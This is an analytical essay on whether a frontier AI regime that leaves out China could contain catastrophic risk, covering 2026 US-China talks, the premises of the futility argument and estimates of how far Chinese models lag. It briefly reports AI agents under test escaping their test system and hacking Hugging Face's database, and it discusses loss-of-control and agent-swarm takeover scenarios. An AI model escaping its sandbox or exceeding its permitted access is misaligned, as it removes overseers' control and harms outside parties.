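# Could a frontier AI regime that excludes China contain catastrophic AI risk?

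## What a frontier AI regime is, and what leaving China out means

A frontier AI regime is a set of binding, enforceable rules among states that govern how developers build, test and release the most capable AI models. As of December 2026 no such regime exists. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed versions of one, and most face the same objection. China is the only country besides the United States with laboratories close to the frontier, so if China stays out, its laboratories will continue their work and the danger will still reach everyone. The futility claim is the conclusion that a regime without China would not reduce catastrophic risk. It may be right, but it depends on assumptions about how firms make these models and what a group of states could do without China.

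### How firms make frontier models

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general ability reached so far, so which models count changes over time. A model that led the field eighteen months ago may be ordinary now. Even models behind today's frontier may be more dangerous than any that existed when a regime was first proposed.

Such a model is a mathematical function with hundreds of billions to trillions of adjustable numbers, which are set by training. The developer feeds the model text, has it predict each next fragment, and slightly adjusts every number in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this over trillions of fragments takes tens of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly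 by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks (such as fixing a piece of software) and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Most of a model's safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon, comes from this later phase, and comparatively little extra training can remove it.

The finished numbers are the model's weights. They fit in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge. Most of the leading firms therefore keep their weights on servers they control and sell access through a website or programming interface, which lets them log use, turn customers away and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. A firm that publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, permanently gives up those powers. This is awkward for anyone writing rules, because a frontier model takes an enormous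 and fairly visible effort to train but can be copied by downloading a file.

Few firms can build frontier models, mainly because of the chips required. The processing power that trains and runs AI models, usually called compute, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, and a leading firm spends billions of dollars a year on it. The supply chain behind the best chips is very narrow. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. Data is less of a barrier, since much of the raw text is public, though firms now pay heavily for expert-written problems and realistic practice tasks. Algorithms spread between firms through papers, departing staff and the models' own outputs. Skilled people are scarce because almost the only way to learn to run training at this scale is to do it.

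The firms that have all of this are mostly American, led by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. China has the engineers, a huge home market and firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, but it has fewer good chips, and its models trail the leading American ones by some months. Capable firms elsewhere, of which Mistral in France is the best known, work at a smaller scale.

### What a regime might require

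The mildest requirement is a risk assessment, in which the developer works out what harm a model could do and shows the result to a regulator before training or releasing it. Outside testing goes further, because a government institute or an independent evaluator checks the developer's account against the model itself. Limits on training are the most intrusive. They could be a licence, a compulsory wait between model generations, or a cap on the compute in any one run, as in a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. Controls on release could include a ban on publishing the weights of models above some level of ability, along with security standards to stop people stealing them. Any of these would need enforcement, which might mean inspections and fines for members and cutting non-members off from chips or markets.

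Some of these measures depend more than others on what non-members do. If member states require their own laboratories to test for a dangerous ability and fix what they find, the fixes have some value whatever China does. A cap on training depends more on non-members' restraint, because members give up abilities that a non-member may then reach first.

The test of the regime is containment, which means keeping the total risk of catastrophe, from inside and outside the regime, below a stated level for a stated time. There are two kinds of risk.

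Misuse risk is the risk that people use an AI model to cause mass harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It depends on who can get a capable model and how well the rest of society has prepared by the time they get it.

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and that people can no longer correct or stop them. It can arise inside a single well-intentioned laboratory, before any outsider has had access to the system.

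### The ways of leaving China out

People who argue about "excluding China" often have different situations in mind. One is a club that never invites China because its founders see China as the problem. The Cold War precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc after 1949. An AI regime like this would be hard to tell apart from an export-control alliance, and Beijing would have little reason to see it as a safety measure.

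Another possibility is that China declines an open invitation, as India, Israel and Pakistan did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they never signed. Countries can also join late or leave. China itself joined the treaty in 1992, twenty-two years after it came into force, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Finally, China could attend meetings, exchange warnings about accidents, and even sign statements of principle without accepting any rule that a Chinese laboratory would have to follow.

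For containment, how China comes to be excluded matters less than the result, which is that the regime operates without China as a member. The hard case is a period of years when American, European and other laboratories obey binding rules while Chinese laboratories are regulated only by Chinese law. The likeliest causes are that China refuses to join or that it takes part in talks without accepting obligations. Late entry would shorten this period, which could matter a lot, because a regime that held the risk down for only four years would have succeeded if China joined in the fifth. A regime that never invited China differs from the other cases mainly in how Beijing might react, since an arrangement that looks hostile could push it to race harder.

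### How things stand in December 2026

The United States and China are discussing AI, but neither has accepted any limit on developing it. Their first talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts, Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion strayed into politics and trade.

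Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in May 2026 to start government talks on AI (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade consultations in the United States, according to a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, in Manhattan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Chip export controls are the strongest lever the United States has over Chinese AI, but *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept them out of the conversation.

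Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later turned this into an agreement on a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House wording quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House said the two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese state agency's notice, *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026), used "artificial intelligence". Both governments promised another round of the dialogue by November.

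Nothing in either part restricts what a laboratory may train or release. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In a post that Stan quotes, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

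*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found no major breakthrough at the summit. But it quoted a more favorable view from Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability last. An incident channel could help if a model escaped its developer's control or if an AI-driven cyberattack was mistaken for a government's. It would reduce the damage from an accident but would not make one less likely.

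In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations six weeks later, Bessent described the channel as still under construction, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, and the November round of talks had not yet taken place, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

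As of 5 December, it is unclear whether that round took place. Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific economic summit. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged closer coordination against AI safety risks and insisted that AI stay under human control, but mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor any agreement on AI.

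The American version contains more. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His phrasing varied between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the first is a much broader commitment. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how this would work. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco could train any model it liked without violating it.

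Trump also told NBC that he and Xi thought some minimum of guardrails would be good but had not discussed what the minimum was (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same trip, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, his administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

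The nearest thing to a multilateral text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched on 9 November at a meeting in the Élysée Palace. Neither the United States nor China signed it. The six states that did are France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as did a few non-profits, including LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that Google and Meta did not sign, and that Bessent took part in the discussions even though his government did not sign. Others can still join, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

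The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. It also includes the statement that no single state, company or organisation can manage all these risks alone, an idea the futility claim takes to its limit. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. But the Call sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained, as Stanciuc reported, that it lacks teeth. Because it has no binding rules or enforcement, the Call is a declaration rather than a regime.

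Its membership is also odd, because several of the most important American developers belong to it and their government does not. A regime with any hope of containing catastrophic risk would need the United States as a member, because American firms build the strongest models. People who debate whether such a regime could do without China tend to take American membership for granted, which is a large assumption in late 2026. Washington's reluctance comes partly from concern about China. AsiaOne reported Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using.

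## The futility argument, premise by premise

People usually state the futility argument as a single claim, that there is no point in slowing down if China won't. The argument has five premises, and someone can accept some of them while rejecting others.

1. Chinese laboratories will reach dangerous capability soon after the leaders do.
2. The members of a regime cannot stop them from outside, for example by withholding chips.
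3. What Chinese laboratories build endangers everyone, including people in member states.
4. Chinese laboratories would be less careful than laboratories that follow the regime's rules.
5. The time that a regime gains is worth too little.

Some people add a sixth premise, that excluding China makes matters worse. Chinese laboratories might work faster in response or overtake members that have slowed down. The argument does not need this premise, but adding it changes the conclusion.

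Each premise is a matter of degree. "Soon" might mean four months or three years, and a regime that cannot stop Chinese laboratories might still delay them. Someone who thinks China is eight months behind, and that eight months of careful work would fix the worst problems, accepts premise 1 but rejects premise 5.

Premise 4 compares Chinese laboratories with laboratories under the rules, not with American laboratories as they behave today. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of the test system and hacked into the database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Pringle (2026) recounts in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. No Chinese laboratory was involved. Even if Chinese laboratories had been no worse than others beforehand, a regime that prevented such accidents would make premise 4 true by making its own members more careful, which is hardly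 an argument against the regime.

### No reduction, too little reduction, or an increase

People who call a regime without China pointless may mean that it would not reduce the risk of catastrophe at all, which is the strict sense of futility. They may instead mean that it would reduce the risk too little to bring it down to an acceptable level, or that it would increase the risk. These claims depend on different premises, which some arithmetic makes easier to identify.

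Suppose that laboratories inside a proposed regime have a 6% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and that laboratories outside it have a 2% chance. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The chance that both groups avoid a catastrophe in a given year is 0.94 × 0.98, or about 92.1%, so the total risk is about 7.9%. If the regime cuts the inside risk to 2% and does nothing about China, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or about 4.0%.

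| Case | Inside risk | Outside risk | Total risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regime | 6% | 2% | 7.9% |
| Regime, outside risk unchanged | 2% | 2% | 4.0% |
| Regime, outside risk rises to 6% | 2% | 6% | 7.9% |
| Regime, outside risk rises to 8% | 2% | 8% | 9.8% |
| Flawless regime, outside risk unchanged | 0% | 2% | 2.0% |

In this example, the regime is futile only if the outside risk rises from 2% to 6%, which is as much as the inside risk falls. Premises 1 to 4 give no reason to expect that rise, because they concern the size of an outside risk that exists with or without a regime. A pessimist about Chinese laboratories could put the outside risk at 6% from the beginning. The total risk would then be 11.6% without the regime and 7.9% with it, a reduction of almost four percentage points.

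The conclusion that the regime would not reduce risk at all requires a further assumption. One possibility is that Chinese laboratories would respond to exclusion, as in premise 6, strongly enough to cancel the gain, though they would be unlikely to cancel it exactly. Another is that the outside risk is so high that the regime makes almost no difference. If Chinese laboratories had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the regime would lower the total risk only from 90.6% to 90.2%, but almost any policy would look hopeless at that level of risk.

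It takes much less to conclude that the reduction is too small. Premises 1 to 4 set a minimum for the total risk, since even a flawless regime would leave the 2% from outside. Rules that bound only members could not hold the total below 1% a year unless they also lowered the outside risk. Over ten years, a 4.0% yearly risk adds up to about a one-in-three chance of at least one catastrophe, compared with 56% without the regime, and one could reasonably find that intolerable. Premise 5 blocks the reply that the regime need only hold the risk down until researchers learn to build safer systems.

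Total risk increases only if premise 6 holds in a strong form, with the outside risk rising by more than the inside risk falls. This happens in the table when the outside risk reaches 8%. Premises 3 and 4 matter too, because a burst of Chinese work would add little danger if Chinese laboratories were careful or if the effects of their accidents stayed within China.

The example treats the two risks as independent, which may be wrong in either direction. If Chinese laboratories advance largely by copying the leaders, slowing the leaders would slow them too, and the outside risk might fall below 2%. But some people who fear a Chinese lead think the first laboratory to build a system far beyond human ability will settle the outcome for everyone. In that case the two risks can't simply be added together, because the outcome depends on who gets there first, and a regime that slowed its members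 by more than their lead would replace a careful winner with a careless one. This seems to me the most serious version of premise 6, and it makes the length of the lead very important.

Without premise 6, the argument mostly supports the view that a regime that excludes China would do too little. That is a reason to go further, for example by bringing China in or tightening limits on chips. It is a reason to have no regime only if the regime also has large downsides.

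### Johnson and Bessent on keeping the lead

American officials worry that restricting AI development would lose the United States its lead over China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, told reporters on 15 September that there could be no moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Two days earlier he had said that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*.

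Bessent has been starker, in June calling China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026). At a Breitbart event in September, he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

Both men accept a version of premise 6, in which rules make the United States lose its lead, but the harm they stress is to national security, so strictly speaking neither is making the futility claim. On this view, a regime could halve the chance of an AI catastrophe and still not be worth adopting. If one takes Bessent literally, no reduction in the risk of accidents could make up for falling behind. Evidence that a regime would make AI safer is therefore not enough to rebut them. One would have to show that it would shrink the lead only slightly, or that the lead matters less than they think.

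Johnson also told reporters that the companies can regulate themselves and should slow down if they want to. Bessent refused to shield them from liability but said they "can slow down any time they want to", as Pringle reported. A voluntary slowdown would reduce the United States' lead over China as much as a compulsory one of the same length. Letting companies slow down is consistent with the two men's worry about China only if they expect companies to slow down very little, or trust them to judge how much of the lead they can give up.

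Their opposition to rules is also narrower than it sounds. Johnson rejected a transnational agency, but said AI needs independent auditors and transparency from developers, and he expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another". His argument about China therefore applies mainly to measures that hold back development, such as a moratorium or a cap on training.

Bessent accepts premise 3, since he regards Chinese models as already dangerous in the hands of attackers, but his own evidence counts against premise 2. He told Congress that Chinese firms distil closed American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of these stronger ones (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). If Chinese laboratories gain much from distillation, American firms control something those laboratories need and might be able to withhold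 it. Bessent's remedy was for American developers to produce more open-source models, which would help them compete for users but would not keep capabilities away from China.

Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread Beijing's capabilities, which amounts to denying premise 1. The title refers to the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when it was actually behind.

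Another objection is that a lead in AI can mean different things. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country could have the best model while the other had more AI in its factories and drones. A higher place on a leaderboard does not by itself let one country dominate another. That depends on a specific gap, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks that the other side cannot detect or recover from. Bauschard does not think the United States should stop while China continues. But he finds that people usually assert the step from "China is ahead" to "China dominates" without arguing for it, and I think he is right.

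### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead but still wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, more capable and no better behaved, could take over much of the internet.

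His September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

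Coordination among democracies would be close to a frontier regime that excludes China, so Amodei must reject some part of the futility argument. He does not reject premise 3 or premise 4. In a passage Bauschard quotes, he writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. The quotation is generous to American companies, since the same essay describes the Hugging Face incident and admits to similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

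He rejects premise 5. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if researchers used the time well. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, but researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

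He also partly accepts premise 6, and this sets a limit on his plan. As Bauschard reports, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if they slowed any further. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. (Beijing's foreign ministry answered the slowdown debate with a warning against fear-mongering.)

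Amodei wants an extra year or two, but Chinese models trail by some months. Democracies can get the rest of that time only by lengthening their lead or reaching an agreement with Beijing, and Amodei wants to try both. He calls for stronger controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, so he rejects premise 2 as well. Anthropic takes the same position in a paper on competition in 2028, in which democracies have a commanding lead if policymakers tighten these controls, and Chinese developers are competitive near the frontier if they don't.

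In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model could help develop later ones. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and partly because he thinks companies can build it safely.

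Amodei discusses China briefly in the November essay. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that the United States has other ways of restraining China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts much of this but thinks it falls well short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would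 resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

Lifland and Amodei agree that time is valuable but disagree about how much of it safety research needs, and much of the case for a regime without China depends on the answer. A longer lead might provide enough time if the research needs one or two years, but if it needs a decade, it looks hard to avoid Lifland's view that such a regime would reduce the risk by too little.

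### What the rules would cost

Many of the rules under discussion may shrink America's lead over China only slightly. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to quantify this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). He considered the bills then being debated, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They would mostly have required large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for abilities such as designing biological weapons, and report bad results to the government.

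He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already tested models, had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. A large company would pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for testing. He expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would cost at most about a thousandth as much as training. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would cost more than the tests, and suggested a figure of about 1%. He added another 1% for outside audits and for technology that tracks the location of chips. If the United States could train a model ten times larger than China's best without these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times larger with them.

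He argued that chip exports matter far more. He cited projections that selling advanced chips to China would shrink the American compute advantage over China from between 10 and 30 times to about two times. He noted that some of the loudest critics of safety rules supported those sales.

Alexander was not even sure that safety rules would slow the United States relative to China. Rules that make companies secure their model weights against AI systems trying to escape also secure them against Chinese spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. Modest rules might also prevent a small disaster that would provoke much harsher rules. He therefore rejects premise 6, at least for mild rules, and his emphasis on export controls conflicts with premise 2. He accepts the race with China as a given and does not ask how much these rules would reduce the risk of catastrophe, which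 could be too little even if they barely slow the United States.

The estimate is also dated, because it covers only disclosure, testing and audits. Alexander said that stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially, and that the Chinese threat might become a relevant objection once China had solved its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s. Stronger proposals came sooner than that. A wait of 60 to 90 days between model generations adds delay as well as expense, and it is a sizeable share of a lead measured in months. The 2% figure therefore does not show that Amodei's November proposals would be a small burden.

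For those, the better argument comes from Forethought, a research organisation. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, asks what would happen if the United States ran its frontier research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research speed rises less than proportionally with compute, so he estimates that this advantage makes research about 1.9 times faster at equal capability. An American laboratory could then give up part of its lead for safety and still match Chinese progress with a fraction of its chips.

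Parrack also doubts that full speed is the fastest way forward, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. But he warns that the lead is barely real if Chinese agents can steal the weights, and that American laboratories are not on track to keep out a determined state. His case against premises 5 and 6 therefore depends on companies using some of the extra time to improve their security.

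*The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, reaches a similar conclusion but adds the condition that Washington make a serious effort to secure reciprocal restraint from China.

### The Toda critique

Other critics think a regime of democracies is too narrow. In June 2026 Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips among trusted partners and deny them to adversaries. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) welcomed his call for binding rules but objected to the closed membership. A biological weapon made with a model's help threatens people whatever their government's alliances, and an AI system that escaped control would not be confined to the coalition's countries either. Ryan concludes that risks with global consequences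 require governance with global reach.

That is premise 3, and it does not prove the conclusion by itself. A regime has to cover the places where disasters start, which are not necessarily the places where people suffer from them. If most of the danger came from American laboratories, as in the invented example, rules that applied only to those laboratories would protect people in Kenya and China too.

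Ryan's point about verification is stronger. A regime needs to monitor activity wherever the risks are, and a closed club can monitor mainly its own members. He adds that states are more likely to obey rules they helped write. He acknowledges that talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, but takes this as a reason to start designing inspections early.

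His precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its founders designed for rivals as well as friends, with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. But China joined late, so the treaty is also an example of a regime that began without one of the powers it most needed.

Ryan describes coordination among democracies as "only the beginning", so he is arguing that a coalition would reduce risk too little, not that it would be useless. He wants a wider regime, with a United Nations process on verification and a body with broad membership that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would require both Washington and Beijing to accept far more than either has so far.

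If they refuse, members could still test any model that a Chinese laboratory published, but they would know much less about the ones it kept private. They might not be able to tell whether the risk from outside the regime was 2% or 6%. In the invented example, the regime halves the danger at 2% and achieves nothing at 6%.

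## How far behind Chinese models are

Premise 1 is that Chinese laboratories will reach dangerous capability soon after the leaders do. How soon depends on the capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching a level of ability and an outside model matching it. Published estimates for Chinese models in 2026 range from about six weeks to about eight months, mostly because people measure different things.

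### From test scores to months

Most estimates start from benchmarks, which score models on a fixed set of tasks, such as repairing faults in real software or answering graduate-level science questions. The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, uses one for its Intelligence Index and chooses the weights itself.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from a record of who answered which questions correctly, even if the students sat different exams. Epoch treats AI models as the students. In the simplest version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so it succeeds half the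 time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. Epoch then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores.

Epoch's data from 2023 to December 2025 shows Chinese models trailing American ones by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch finds the best Chinese model available and looks back to the last day on which the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. The longest gap ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it.

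Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so the lag between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch re-estimated them many times from resampled data and leniently counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. If the open model must have a higher score outright, the lag is six months.

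The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also runs its own tests and analyzes the results using item response theory. It has given equal weight to five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and keeps some of its tasks private.

Chatbot Arena rates models by user votes instead of benchmarks. Visitors put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model with a 400-point lead is favored ten to one to win a vote.

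### Why 2.7% and seven months can both be right

Stanford's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models on user votes at 2.7%. Even a gap this small is compatible with Chinese models being seven months behind.

Ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage of a rating means little. If the leader has 1,500 points, 2.7% is about 40 points, and the leader should win about 56% of votes. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the odds on each vote unchanged but shrink the gap to 1.6%. The gap in time depends on how fast the leaders gain points. If they gained 70 a year, 40 points would equal about seven months of their progress.

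Benchmarks can also hide a gap between two models when both score close to 100%. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. On three sets of competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96% to 97% of the problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96% to 100%. But DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79% on a test of abstract reasoning, and 44% against 78% on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language.

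Across all five fields, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, though the two appeared level in mathematics.

### The Chinese models of 2026

According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performs as well as American models released only two months earlier. CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, so it could not have picked tests because V4 Pro did badly on them.

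In June 2026, the Beijing firm Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and ranked its performance between that of two Anthropic models from that spring. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall performance matched that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which put it six months behind. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, looked closer to parity with US models. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, on 12. The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score.

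The choice of tests explains much of that difference. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01, and Moonshot's own list of tests included no hacking, biology or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

K3 was much further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of joint testing by the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards taking control. K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).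 K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it could probably attack a small, badly defended company without help. The institutes called the assessment preliminary, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench.

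Two months later, another Chinese model was much better at this. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in April. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other evidence supports their finding. They cite a CAISI assessment of 17 September that rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Barry's analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

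The strongest Chinese open-weight model as of early December is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on 23 October. At launch it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

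In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is better suited to comparisons over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The lag was therefore 52 days when Moonshot announced the model, 64 when it published the weights on 4 November, and 93 by 3 December. Because the lag grows daily until the next Chinese release, an average over time, like Epoch's, is longer than a figure from launch day.

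Raschka also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than K3.1 Pro.

| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, ECI | 2023–2025 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, ECI | January–May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | April 2026 | 8 |
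| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | June 2026 | 4 |
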